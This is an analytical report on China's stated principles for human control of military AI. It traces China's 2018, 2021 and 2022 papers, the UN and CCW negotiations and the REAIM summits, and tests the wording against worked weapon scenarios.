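# China's human control principles for military AI: its papers, its initiatives and the declarations it did not endorse

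## Human control of weapons and the forums where states discuss it

In the debate about military artificial intelligence (AI), human control means that people must be able to direct a weapon system and stop it. The Chinese government has asked for human control of AI-enabled weapons since 2021. Since 2025 it has also applied its term for AI that serves human well-being, 以人为本 ("people-centered", or "human-centered" in some official English versions), to military AI. It has not endorsed three international texts on the military use of AI: the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), the Blueprint for Action from a summit in Seoul (2024), and the declaration of a summit in A Coruña, Spain (2026). Neither these texts nor China's own papers on the subject are treaties.

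Armed forces use AI for logistics, intelligence, planning and training as well as in weapons. The debate about human control centres on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The United Nations (UN) calls these lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term with no agreed definition.

### Four points of control in one weapon

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. In many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. A loitering munition could also pick its own target. Software on board would compare the camera images with a stored profile of a tank, and the aircraft would attack when the match was close enough.

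People can control this weapon at several points, starting with its design. Engineers decide what counts as a tank, how closely an object must match the target profile, how long the aircraft can stay up and whether it carries a radio link. They also decide what to test it on, which matters because a profile that works on tanks in open country may wrongly match tractors in a village.

When launching this weapon, a commander chooses the place, the time and the number of munitions. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. The commander has to make much of that judgment before anyone knows which vehicle the munition will hit.

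An operator may supervise the munition during its flight if there is a communications link. If the operator hesitates, the munition does not strike when each attack needs approval, but it does strike when the operator can only veto an attack.

Someone may also be able to stop the weapon by ordering it to turn back or destroy itself. That depends on a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and on a person noticing the mistake in time. An operator responsible for twenty aircraft will notice less than one responsible for a single aircraft.

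Suppose an army buys a version without a radio link and launches it into a marked area with a two-hour limit. People made careful decisions about its design and launch, but nobody can intervene afterwards. Governments would disagree about whether that counts as human control.

### Why the term has no agreed meaning

Diplomats and specialists have argued over the term for years in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in Geneva that discusses LAWS. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) trace the disagreements up to the end of 2025 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. One disagreement is over how much human involvement humanitarian law requires. Some states say it requires "meaningful human control", which implies constant, analytical decisions by a person. Others say the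 involvement required depends on the context of use. The munition without a link might meet the context-dependent standard over open sea but not over a town, and under the stricter reading it looks doubtful in both places.

The chair of the group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, offered the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, and most states accepted it in 2025. India and Israel had reservations and questioned, among other things, whether the phrase would leave it unclear if control is necessary in all phases of design, deployment and use.

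States also disagree about whether such control is already a legal duty. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires it. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful guidance for complying with the law, not legal requirements. If Austria is right, every army must already maintain human control, with or without a new treaty. On the American view, an army may do without it if it can comply with the law by other means.

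States also disagree about which weapons the requirement covers, which matters because even the strictest rule on human control does not apply to weapons outside the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and also engage targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because weapons that injure people or destroy objects might otherwise be excluded. China's own definition is much narrower than most.

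The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in a session that ran overnight from 4 to 5 September 2026. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) says the report characterizes LAWS, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It also says delegates cut references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and holds Russia and the United States, among others, responsible for the cuts. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (Reuters) also reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment. For the loitering munition, the cuts mostly affect the stage when engineers design and develop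 it. States have agreed that human control is required, but not on how early it must begin.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's parties began holding informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the GGE at the end of 2016. The group has met since 2017. China is a party to the treaty and prefers this forum to the others.

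The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. A decision passes when no state objects, and states that dislike a text often let it through once the other side has removed the parts they most oppose.

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on an instrument by September 2026. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the membership, which would have been enough under majority voting. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal failed. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and left its legal nature open. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding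 instrument was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

One argument for consensus is that a text accepted by Russia and the United States, however weak, covers states that build these weapons, while a stronger text without them would not. But consensus also limits progress. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, records years of modest outcomes at the GGE despite a clear majority for binding rules.

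### The General Assembly and its majority votes

Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Draft disarmament resolutions go first to its First Committee, usually in October or November, and then to the full Assembly in December. They can pass by majority vote, and no state has a veto. The resulting resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states.

Support for the Assembly's yearly resolution on LAWS has barely changed. The first received 164 votes in favour in committee in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In the full Assembly, the second received 166, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the third received 164. The committee approved another in October 2026 with 163. Some states have changed their votes, including the United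 States, which voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025.

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Of the 96 states that attended, many welcomed the chance to discuss human rights and the use of autonomous weapons outside war. The Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons alongside humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch reports that the GGE narrowed its own text to humanitarian law alone.

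The two forums provide different evidence of a government's position. The General Assembly usually records how each country voted. In autumn 2025, 49 of the First Committee's 63 texts went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations. An abstention does not block a text, but it shows that a state withheld its support. The CCW decides by consensus, so an objection can block a decision, and an adopted decision comes with no list of which states supported it and which merely stayed silent.

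### The REAIM summits and voluntary endorsement

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are held outside the UN. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the second in Seoul in September 2024, and the third, postponed from September 2025, in A Coruña in February 2026. Governments, companies and academics take part. At the end of each summit, the hosts put forward a text and each government decides whether to endorse it, so no state can block it for the others.

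At the summit in The Hague, representatives of 57 governments, including China's, agreed on a call to action. Russia, which the organisers had not invited, was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not join. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join either. The US State Department presented a separate document, its Political Declaration, at the same summit, and China has not endorsed it.

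According to Bruun and colleagues' summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, some governments see initiatives outside the UN as useful but worry that they could cause fragmentation and undermine more inclusive work within it.

### What an endorsement commits a state to

An endorsement is a state's public support for a non-binding text. Parliaments do not ratify it, courts cannot enforce it, no inspectors check compliance, and a government can withdraw it without breaking international law. If the text repeats existing law, such as the duty of armies to use AI in accordance with their international obligations, that law binds the state whether or not it endorses the text.

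An endorsement still gives other governments, journalists and citizens a sentence to quote when a state's conduct departs from it, and it can bring a seat at follow-up meetings. A US official described the Political Declaration as "a launch pad for sustained dialogue among endorsing states". Supporters of such texts value their flexibility and how quickly governments can agree on them. Opponents fear that the texts take the place of a treaty, and a member of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States of trying to use its Declaration to undermine one.

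A missing endorsement is weak evidence of what a state believes, because its government may reject the whole text, dislike one paragraph or object to whoever drafted it. A position paper states one government's views and is not binding, even on that government.

### Who speaks for China

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China on these matters, and its Department of Arms Control handles them in Beijing. In Geneva, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs and other delegates speak in the CCW. In New York, its UN diplomats make statements and explain votes in the First Committee. Foreign Ministry spokespeople answer journalists' questions, and Ministry of National Defense spokespeople sometimes answer military ones. Other bodies may publish a text first. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two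 days before the Foreign Ministry published its English translation.

A paper the government submits to the UN carries more weight than a spokesperson's reply at a press conference. Chinese scholars also attend the summits and publish on military AI. Their remarks can offer insight into thinking in Beijing, but they do not commit the government.

### Three kinds of evidence about China's reasons

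Governments seldom explain fully why they support one text and not another. The evidence for China's reasons comes from explanations Chinese officials gave for a particular decision, general positions from which one can infer a reason, and explanations by analysts, foreign officials or journalists.

States disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal". Those that wanted to keep it, including China, pointed out that it appears in the GGE's mandate and title. China's own definition of autonomous weapons is narrow, so it may also have wanted the talks to cover few weapons, whether or not a delegate said so. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disputes to states' vested interests in how broad or narrow the group's work should be, but they are writing about states in general and do not claim to know what Chinese officials had in mind. These explanations could all be true.

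Each kind of reason can mislead. A stated reason is the one a government wants others to believe, and it may be only part of the actual reason. An inferred reason often also applies to cases where the state acted differently. For example, China's preference for UN forums cannot by itself explain its refusal in Seoul, because China joined the call to action at the summit in The Hague, which also took place outside the UN. A reason given by a third party is only as reliable as that party's access to the facts, and a rival government has its own interest in how China's decisions are explained.

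### Documents and decisions, 2018 to 2026

Votes are listed in the order for, against, abstaining. The count on nuclear command systems is from the First Committee vote, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

| Date | Document or decision |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | China submits a position paper on LAWS to the GGE |
| November 2019 | CCW parties endorse guiding principles on LAWS |
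| December 2021 | China issues its position paper on military applications of AI |
| July 2022 | China submits a working paper on LAWS to the GGE |
| February 2023 | REAIM summit in The Hague issues its call to action |
| February 2023 | The United States launches the Political Declaration |
| October 2023 | China launches the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | The United States issues the revised Political Declaration |
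| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly adopts Resolution 78/241 on LAWS (First Committee vote: 164–5–8) |
| September 2024 | REAIM summit in Seoul issues the Blueprint for Action |
| November 2024 | The presidents of China and the United States affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/62 on LAWS (166–3–15) |
| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain |
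| 6 November 2025 | First Committee approves a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems (115–8–44) |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly adopts Resolution 80/57 on LAWS (164–6–7) |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly adopts Resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain (167–5–5) |
| February 2026 | REAIM summit in A Coruña issues its declaration |
| September 2026 | GGE adopts its final report on the 2024–2026 mandate |
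| October 2026 | First Committee approves a further resolution on LAWS (163 in favour) |
| November 2026 | CCW Review Conference agrees on a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument on LAWS |

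## The 2021 position paper on military applications of AI

China first set out a general position on military AI at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021. The treaty's parties hold these conferences about every five years to review the convention and decide its future work. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the position paper on the opening day. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), he called it China's first proposal to regulate the military applications of AI and the first of its kind under the convention. China had already given the GGE a paper on LAWS in 2018, so both claims are true only if military AI is a broader subject than autonomous weapons.

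The official English text of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) is about 800 words long. It has an introduction and eight paragraphs of requests, each on a different theme. The conference records of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, list it as a working paper in English only, alongside papers from the ICRC, the Holy See and Russia. Any party can submit a working paper, and the conference does not have to act on it.

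In the introduction, China calls on states to seek consensus through dialogue and establish "an effective governance regime", so that military AI does not cause serious harm or even disaster. It expects this to build trust between countries, maintain global strategic stability, prevent an arms race and reduce humanitarian concerns. Only the last of these benefits concerns the people a weapon might hit rather than relations between states. The day after the submission, Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin told reporters that China wanted to promote the concept of "smart for good", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military*.

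Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, had raised the paper's themes days earlier at a Tsinghua University forum on 4 and 5 December. He recommended regulating military AI through international law, ethics, technology and governance, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA.

### What the eight headings ask of states

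On strategic security, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to develop and apply military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It warns that doing otherwise could lead to miscalculation and escalation and upset the strategic balance. Li was blunter when he presented the paper, saying that great powers should "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The paper itself asks for restraint in how states develop such systems and in the kind of superiority they seek, but leaves them free to build the weapons.

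In the paper's paragraph on military policies, China explicitly accepts that countries will keep developing advanced weapons and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities". It says they must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and it opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security.

On law and ethics, China asks countries to put people's well-being first, follow the principle of "AI for good" and observe "national or regional ethical norms". It also says that new weapons must comply with humanitarian law and other applicable international law, and that states should try to reduce collateral casualties and prevent misuse and indiscriminate effects. The legal part mostly repeats duties that armies already have. The ethical part sets no common standard, since each country or region may apply its own norms.

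The sentence on human control appears under the fourth heading, technological security. There the paper also says that countries need to make AI more secure, reliable and manageable, improve how they assess it, protect its data and restrict the military use of that data. In the paragraph on research and development, China calls for "self-restraint" in AI research, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, human responsibility, an accountability mechanism and training for operators.

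Under risk management, the sixth heading, China calls for "tiered and categorized regulation", which would presumably put stricter rules on riskier uses, but it does not name the tiers or say which weapons would fall into them. It also says states should avoid premature use of technologies with potentially serious consequences, study the risks of AI and limit its proliferation. Under rules-making, China asks states to talk to one another and to companies, researchers and international organisations, and to work towards "a universal international regime", but does not specify whether that regime would be a treaty.

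The last heading, international cooperation, is partly about trade in technology. The paper calls on developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and on all countries to avoid "overstretching the notion of national security" and remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. The call to remove barriers is hard to reconcile with the request to limit proliferation two headings earlier. Governments that want to stop military AI from spreading often use export controls, which are the kind of barrier China wants removed. Because the same chips and software have civilian and military uses, China would have to explain which controls it considers legitimate, and the paper does not do this.

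### Four phrases about human control

Most of the paper's requests begin with "countries need to". The English text uses "must" three times, all in the paragraph on technological security, twice for human control and once for data security. Human control is therefore among China's firmest demands, judging by the choice of verb, though the position paper is not binding.

"Relevant weapon systems must be under human control" does not specify who must ensure that control, though presumably countries must, since the paragraph opens by addressing them. The harder problem is the word "relevant", which China also uses twice in the preceding paragraph and never explains. It could cover every weapon that contains AI, weapons that choose their own targets, or only the few systems that China counts as LAWS. The sentence also does not specify the stage at which people must have control, and each of the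 four points of control in the loitering munition could satisfy it on some reading.

China's position paper covers military AI in general, but its sentence on human control covers only weapon systems. That leaves out programs that recommend targets to an officer, which may do more than the missile to determine who dies. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a Tsinghua University report on the politics of "human control", expect that as combat speeds up, people will depend more on machine recommendations and make wrong decisions because of them.

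The second half of the sentence reads "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". "At any time" would include the last seconds before impact, but "must" applies to the efforts, so a state that tried and failed to build in a way of stopping the weapon could say that it had complied. "Suspension" is also an odd word for munitions. An operator can pause a patrolling drone and restart it later, whereas a missile in flight can only turn away, crash or destroy itself. China does not say which of these counts as suspension.

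The third phrase comes from the research and development paragraph, under which countries need to "implement necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons" after fully considering the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. The phrase covers every stage from design onwards and applies to "weapons" without the qualifier "relevant". The weak point is the word "necessary", because the state that owns the weapon decides how much interaction the situation requires. Interaction might mean a test engineer reading data, a planner entering coordinates or an operator approving each shot.

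Both the life cycle approach and the adjustable standard predate the 2021 paper. According to Zhu and colleagues, the GGE's 2019 guiding principles proposed exploring human control at different stages of a weapon's life. They also describe a 2018 American paper in which "appropriate" human judgment meant that no fixed standard fits every case. China's "necessary" interaction works in much the same way, although the two governments seldom present their positions as similar.

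In the fourth phrase, China asks countries to regard the human as "the final subject of responsibility". This concerns blame after an attack more than control during one. An army could launch a weapon that nobody can recall and still hold the commander responsible for what it hits. The phrase does rule out the defence that no person is answerable because the machine made the decision. It does not settle who is answerable when the engineer, the commander and the operator each made part of the mistake. For that, China relies on an "accountability mechanism" that each country would design for itself.

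### The Chinese wording

The CCW's records hold the paper only in English, but Chinese officials have since restated its principles in Chinese, with wording that differs in places. These later statements show how China expresses the same principles at home and at the UN.

The Chinese and English wording differs most clearly in one heading. In 2025 China sent the UN a document on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which lists the eight themes of the 2021 paper. Seven match the English, but the fifth is 研发操作, "research, development and operation", where the English has only "research and development". The Chinese heading fits the paragraph better, because training operators and interacting with a weapon throughout its life involve use as well as design. Someone who reads only the English heading could think these requests apply mainly in the laboratory.

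The control clauses also differ in strength. On 30 November 2023 the defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian called for ensuring that the weapon systems concerned are 永远处于人类控制之下, "always under human control" (China's Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023) carries the transcript). The control clause in the 2021 English text has no "always". The text uses "at any time" only for suspension, where the word "efforts" softens it. Taken literally, Wu's version would require human control throughout a weapon's flight. The 2025 document uses a third form, 确保由人控制相关武器系统, "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". This is clearer than "under human control" because it makes people the ones who act, but it drops "always" from that clause and still leaves "relevant" undefined.

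The awkward English phrase about responsibility is easier to understand from the Chinese, which reads 人类是最终责任主体 in the 2025 text. 责任主体 is the ordinary expression for the party that bears responsibility, and 人类 means human beings as a kind, here as opposed to machines. So the principle is that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It does not identify a responsible individual, although the singular "human" in the English can suggest that it does.

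### Well-being as the aim, control as a condition

The 2021 paper covers people's well-being and human control in different paragraphs. The paragraph on law and ethics calls on countries to put well-being "front and center" when they develop, deploy and use weapons. Human control appears under technological security, alongside reliability and data protection. The English phrase about well-being probably translates 以人为本, since Wu paired 以人为本 with 智能向善 ("AI for good") in 2023 and the English text has the two ideas in the same order.

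The "people-centered" principle concerns the purpose of military AI, though its name can suggest that people are in charge. The human control principle concerns the relation between a person and a weapon, and a state can satisfy either principle without the other. An officer who personally selects every house in a village for bombing has complete control of the weapons but does nothing for the well-being of the people who live there. An automatic gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a city protects its residents, even if nobody approves each shot.

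The principles of human control and well-being can also conflict. Zhu and colleagues report the American view that AI can help autonomous weapons strike faster and more precisely and reduce losses among troops. If tests showed that a machine hit fewer civilians by mistake than human operators did, the well-being principle would favor removing the operators, while the control principle would require keeping them and accepting more mistakes. China's 2021 paper gives no rule for this case. Its English text uses "must" for control and "need to" for well-being, which suggests that control should prevail, but this difference in wording is weak evidence. China's 2025 document puts human control under the heading of 以人为本, which makes the conflict less visible but does not resolve it.

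### An anti-ship missile that picks its own target

The crew of a destroyer learns that an enemy frigate is 200 kilometres away. Their missile flies at about 250 metres a second and needs a little over 13 minutes to get there. In that time a frigate moving at 30 knots can travel 12 kilometres, so the crew cannot aim at a fixed point. They send the missile to the area where the frigate should be. A tanker and a fishing boat are also in that area. When the missile is 20 kilometres away, it switches on its radar, compares the ships it detects with stored profiles and chooses one, which it hits 80 seconds later.

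The navy could buy the missile with a two-way data link, which lets an operator see the chosen target and call off the attack. It could also choose a version without the link, because radio signals can reveal the missile and the enemy can jam them. The table shows how the 2021 wording applies to the version without the link.

| Phrase | Reading that allows it | Reading that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
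| "relevant weapon systems" | Only systems that meet China's narrow definition of LAWS, which this missile does not | Any weapon that chooses a target after launch |
| "under human control" | The commander controls the attack by choosing the area, the time and the target profiles | A person can direct the missile until it hits |
| "efforts … to ensure human suspension at any time" | Engineers considered a link and fitted a self-destruct timer instead | A person can call off the attack during the last 80 seconds |
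| "necessary human-machine interaction" | On an empty ocean, planning before launch is enough | Near a shipping lane, an operator has to confirm the target |
| "final subject of responsibility" | The commander answers for whatever the missile hits | None |

The narrow reading of "relevant" also exempts a government from the second and third rows, because the control and suspension clauses concern only relevant systems. The fourth row still applies because it refers to weapons in general, and under it the tanker's presence counts against the missile. The strictest reading would forbid a type of weapon that navies have used for decades, and China would probably have said so if it had meant that.

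The version with a link satisfies the strict readings as long as the link works. The operator has 80 seconds to notice that the missile has selected the tanker, and would have 20 if the missile flew four times as fast. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can suspend the attack, and whether the missile destroys itself or carries on depends on how the engineers programmed it. The paper has no rule for that choice, although the situation could arise often in a war between two modern navies.

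In the same issue of its newsletter, CNA summarised an article on the Chinese armed forces' website that called for drones at sea to be able to act independently if they lost contact with other forces. Another article, in the armed forces' newspaper, predicted that machines would take the lead in carrying out operations, with people responsible for planning, final decisions and "top-level control". These are the opinions of individual officers and researchers, not government policy. The newspaper's prediction is compatible with human control at launch, but letting drones act independently after losing contact is hard to reconcile with suspension at any time, unless "efforts" is read very loosely.

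### Critics of the paper

The harshest review came from the technology news site The Next Web. *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" and objected that it did not mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets. The paper contains no ban, and the word "autonomous" does not appear in its English text, even though it was written for the treaty body that discusses autonomous weapons. But the article quotes the passage on law and ethics and omits the one on human control, which on a strict reading does restrict such machines. A fairer complaint is that China worded the restriction so loosely that a state could build the weapons and still claim to observe it.

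Megha Pardhi, who studies the Chinese military at the Takshashila Institution in India, argued more carefully in Asia Times that AI is a collection of techniques shared by civilian and military products, so a general regulation is impossible and the caveats might make the proposal meaningless. She noted that China wants to restrict the military use of AI data, but an army can use a model that a company trained on civilian data, which would make the restriction very hard to apply.

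The paper does not mention verification. China proposes no inspections, no declarations of which weapons a state holds and no body to receive complaints. Human control would be hard to inspect in any case, because two missiles may look identical even if only one has software that waits for an operator's approval, and an army can change that setting overnight. A first position paper rarely contains a verification scheme, so the absence proves little about China's sincerity, but it does mean that no other government could check whether China followed its own principles.

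Another criticism is that China wanted to restrain the United States, which it saw as the stronger military power in AI. Pardhi thought Beijing was probably calling for regulation because it feared it could not catch up or doubted its own capabilities. She also considered the opposite explanation, that the Chinese armed forces had already reached the level they wanted, but found it unlikely. She cited no Chinese official for either.

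The wording gives the suspicion some support. "Hegemony" and "absolute military advantage" are terms Chinese officials commonly use about the United States. The passage on barriers in science and technology describes what American sanctions were doing to Chinese companies, and three days before Li submitted the paper, the US Treasury had sanctioned SenseTime, China's largest AI company, as CNA's newsletter also reported. The paper opposes "drawing ideological lines", and *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) reports that Wang accused Washington of drawing such lines at the briefing where he presented the paper. China has since openly used the principle against the United States. In March 2026, when asked about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin condemned letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions, according to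 the ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*.

This makes it likely that restraining the United States was one aim of the paper, though not necessarily the only one. The 2026 statement is also weak evidence about China's aims in 2021. A government can believe that weapons need human control and also want to criticize a rival whose weapons lack it. The paper's requests are addressed to every country, so other governments can use them to criticize China.

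Pardhi's argument that two phrases were also borrowed from nuclear policy is weaker. She took the word "proliferation" to mean that China regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, but diplomats also use the word for missiles and small arms. She compared the sentence about never using AI to start a war to a pledge of no first use. Such a pledge limits when a state will use a particular weapon, whereas this sentence is a call for all states not to start wars, which the UN Charter already forbids in nearly all circumstances.

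### The case for a substantive first proposal

Pardhi credited China with taking the lead in shaping the discussion, and the timing supports her. Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm institute's yearbook, that for a decade, until 2023, governments discussed AI and security almost exclusively as a question of autonomous weapons. China had raised strategic stability, data, research, proliferation and help for developing countries together more than a year earlier. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), a comment in China Daily, praised the paper as an attempt to keep AI from becoming a new field for an arms race. Such praise is expected from a state newspaper, but the claim that the paper was early does not depend on it.

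*人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu, 2021), another Tsinghua report, places China's position paper beside two official documents on military AI from the preceding weeks. NATO's defence ministers adopted their first AI strategy, which included principles of responsible use, on 21 October 2021, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit published guidelines on responsible AI on 15 November. Zhu and colleagues later grouped China's paper with the NATO strategy and a US Defense Department strategy of June 2022, and described them as soft ethical rules that major powers and military organisations were using to tighten their supervision of the technology.

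The documents also differ in who is expected to follow them. NATO wrote its strategy for its own members. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines apply the Pentagon's ethical principles to the commercial prototypes it buys, so an official can ask whether a particular contract met them. In its 2021 paper, China addressed its requests to "countries" in general and did not say how its own armed forces carry them out. The paper was more ambitious as diplomacy because it proposed norms for everyone, but it reveals less about Chinese practice.

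Zhu and colleagues base their report on government documents, 21 interviews with delegation members and six GGE sessions they observed. They concede that "human control" remains an unclear concept but argue that this vagueness gave governments room to explain their different positions, after the GGE had spent years debating the meaning of "autonomy" and "automation" without progress. A paper meant to start a discussion can leave terms undefined if its drafters define them later. In its next working paper to the GGE, submitted in July 2022, China reminded the group of the 2021 proposals and welcomed "positive feedback" (China, 2022).

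## The papers of 2018 and 2022: which weapons China wants banned

China's 2022 working paper distinguishes autonomous weapons that states should ban from those they may keep, a distinction its 2021 paper did not make. The criteria for the ban come from a list China gave the GGE in 2018.

### The five characteristics of 2018

China already supported a ban of some kind in December 2016, when it called for a binding protocol on the use of LAWS. The model was the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently but does not cover developing or producing them.

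The GGE met again in April 2018. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the session for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. China submitted a new position paper, and Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five characteristics by which it described LAWS:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
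- Autonomy: nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility for termination: once someone has started the device, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: the device learns from its environment and expands its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

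Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the list to mean that a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition. On that reading, a system that people could shut down after a malfunction would not qualify, and neither would one that could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post that links to a journal article, likewise calls the five features "essential" and the definition "somewhat narrow".

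China's position on a treaty moved twice within days. According to Kania, the 2018 paper did not repeat China's earlier support for a protocol and asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. Then on 13 April the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that the delegation stressed that the ban would cover "use only", so a state could still develop, build and stockpile the weapons. On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania thought the diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. The contest did not formally contradict the proposal, since the ban would cover only use and the swarms probably lacked some of the five characteristics.

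### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons in 2022

In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China asks states to sort autonomous weapons into two categories, then "prohibit the unacceptable parts and regulate the acceptable parts". Unacceptable weapons have the five characteristics that China listed in 2018, with small changes of wording, such as "indiscriminate killing" instead of "indiscriminate effect".

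The more important change is that the list described LAWS as a whole in 2018 but only the worst autonomous weapons in 2022. On Kania's reading, a weapon that lacked one feature on the 2018 list fell outside the discussion. Under the 2022 paper, weapons that do not fit the list still need regulation. China adds that this division should not get in the way of further talks on the definition of LAWS.

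The wording leaves some doubt about whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. China writes that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, which could mean that a ban requires even more features or that a weapon could be unacceptable for other reasons. The next paragraph says that for systems "with all of the five characteristics", the international community "could consider" a legal instrument like the one on blinding lasers. This makes all five together sufficient for a ban, but it does not rule out banning a weapon with only four. However, China proposes banning no other weapons, so in practice its ban covers those with all five.

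Acceptable weapons, by contrast, "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". China explains that this means people can use them in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the principles of humanitarian law, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution. This is stricter than the 2021 wording, which had no "always" in the control clause and called only for "efforts" to ensure suspension.

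Human control is therefore a criterion in both categories. A weapon can be unacceptable only if nobody intervenes during its task and nobody can stop it. It is acceptable only if people control it all the time. A weapon that people control only some of the time is in neither category.

### Three weapons under the two tests

A warship has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar tracks an object, its computer checks the speed and course, and the gun fires without human approval. The crew can switch the mode off.

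The loitering munition described earlier now has software that chooses which tank to attack. An operator watches the video and can abort the attack until the moment of impact.

Soldiers release a small drone with no radio towards an area where they expect enemy vehicles, and it attacks whatever matches its stored profile. If it finds no match within an hour, its battery runs out and it falls. None of the three weapons learns after launch.

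| Criterion | Gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition with abort link | Drone without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Probably, although it fires at missiles | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the whole task | No, the crew supervises | No, the operator supervises | Yes, unless planning is part of the task |
| No way to terminate | No | No, while the link works | Yes, unless the empty battery counts |
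| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No | No | No |
| Does China's ban cover it? | No | No | No |
| Does it pass the "acceptable" test? | Probably | While the link works | No, because nobody can suspend it |

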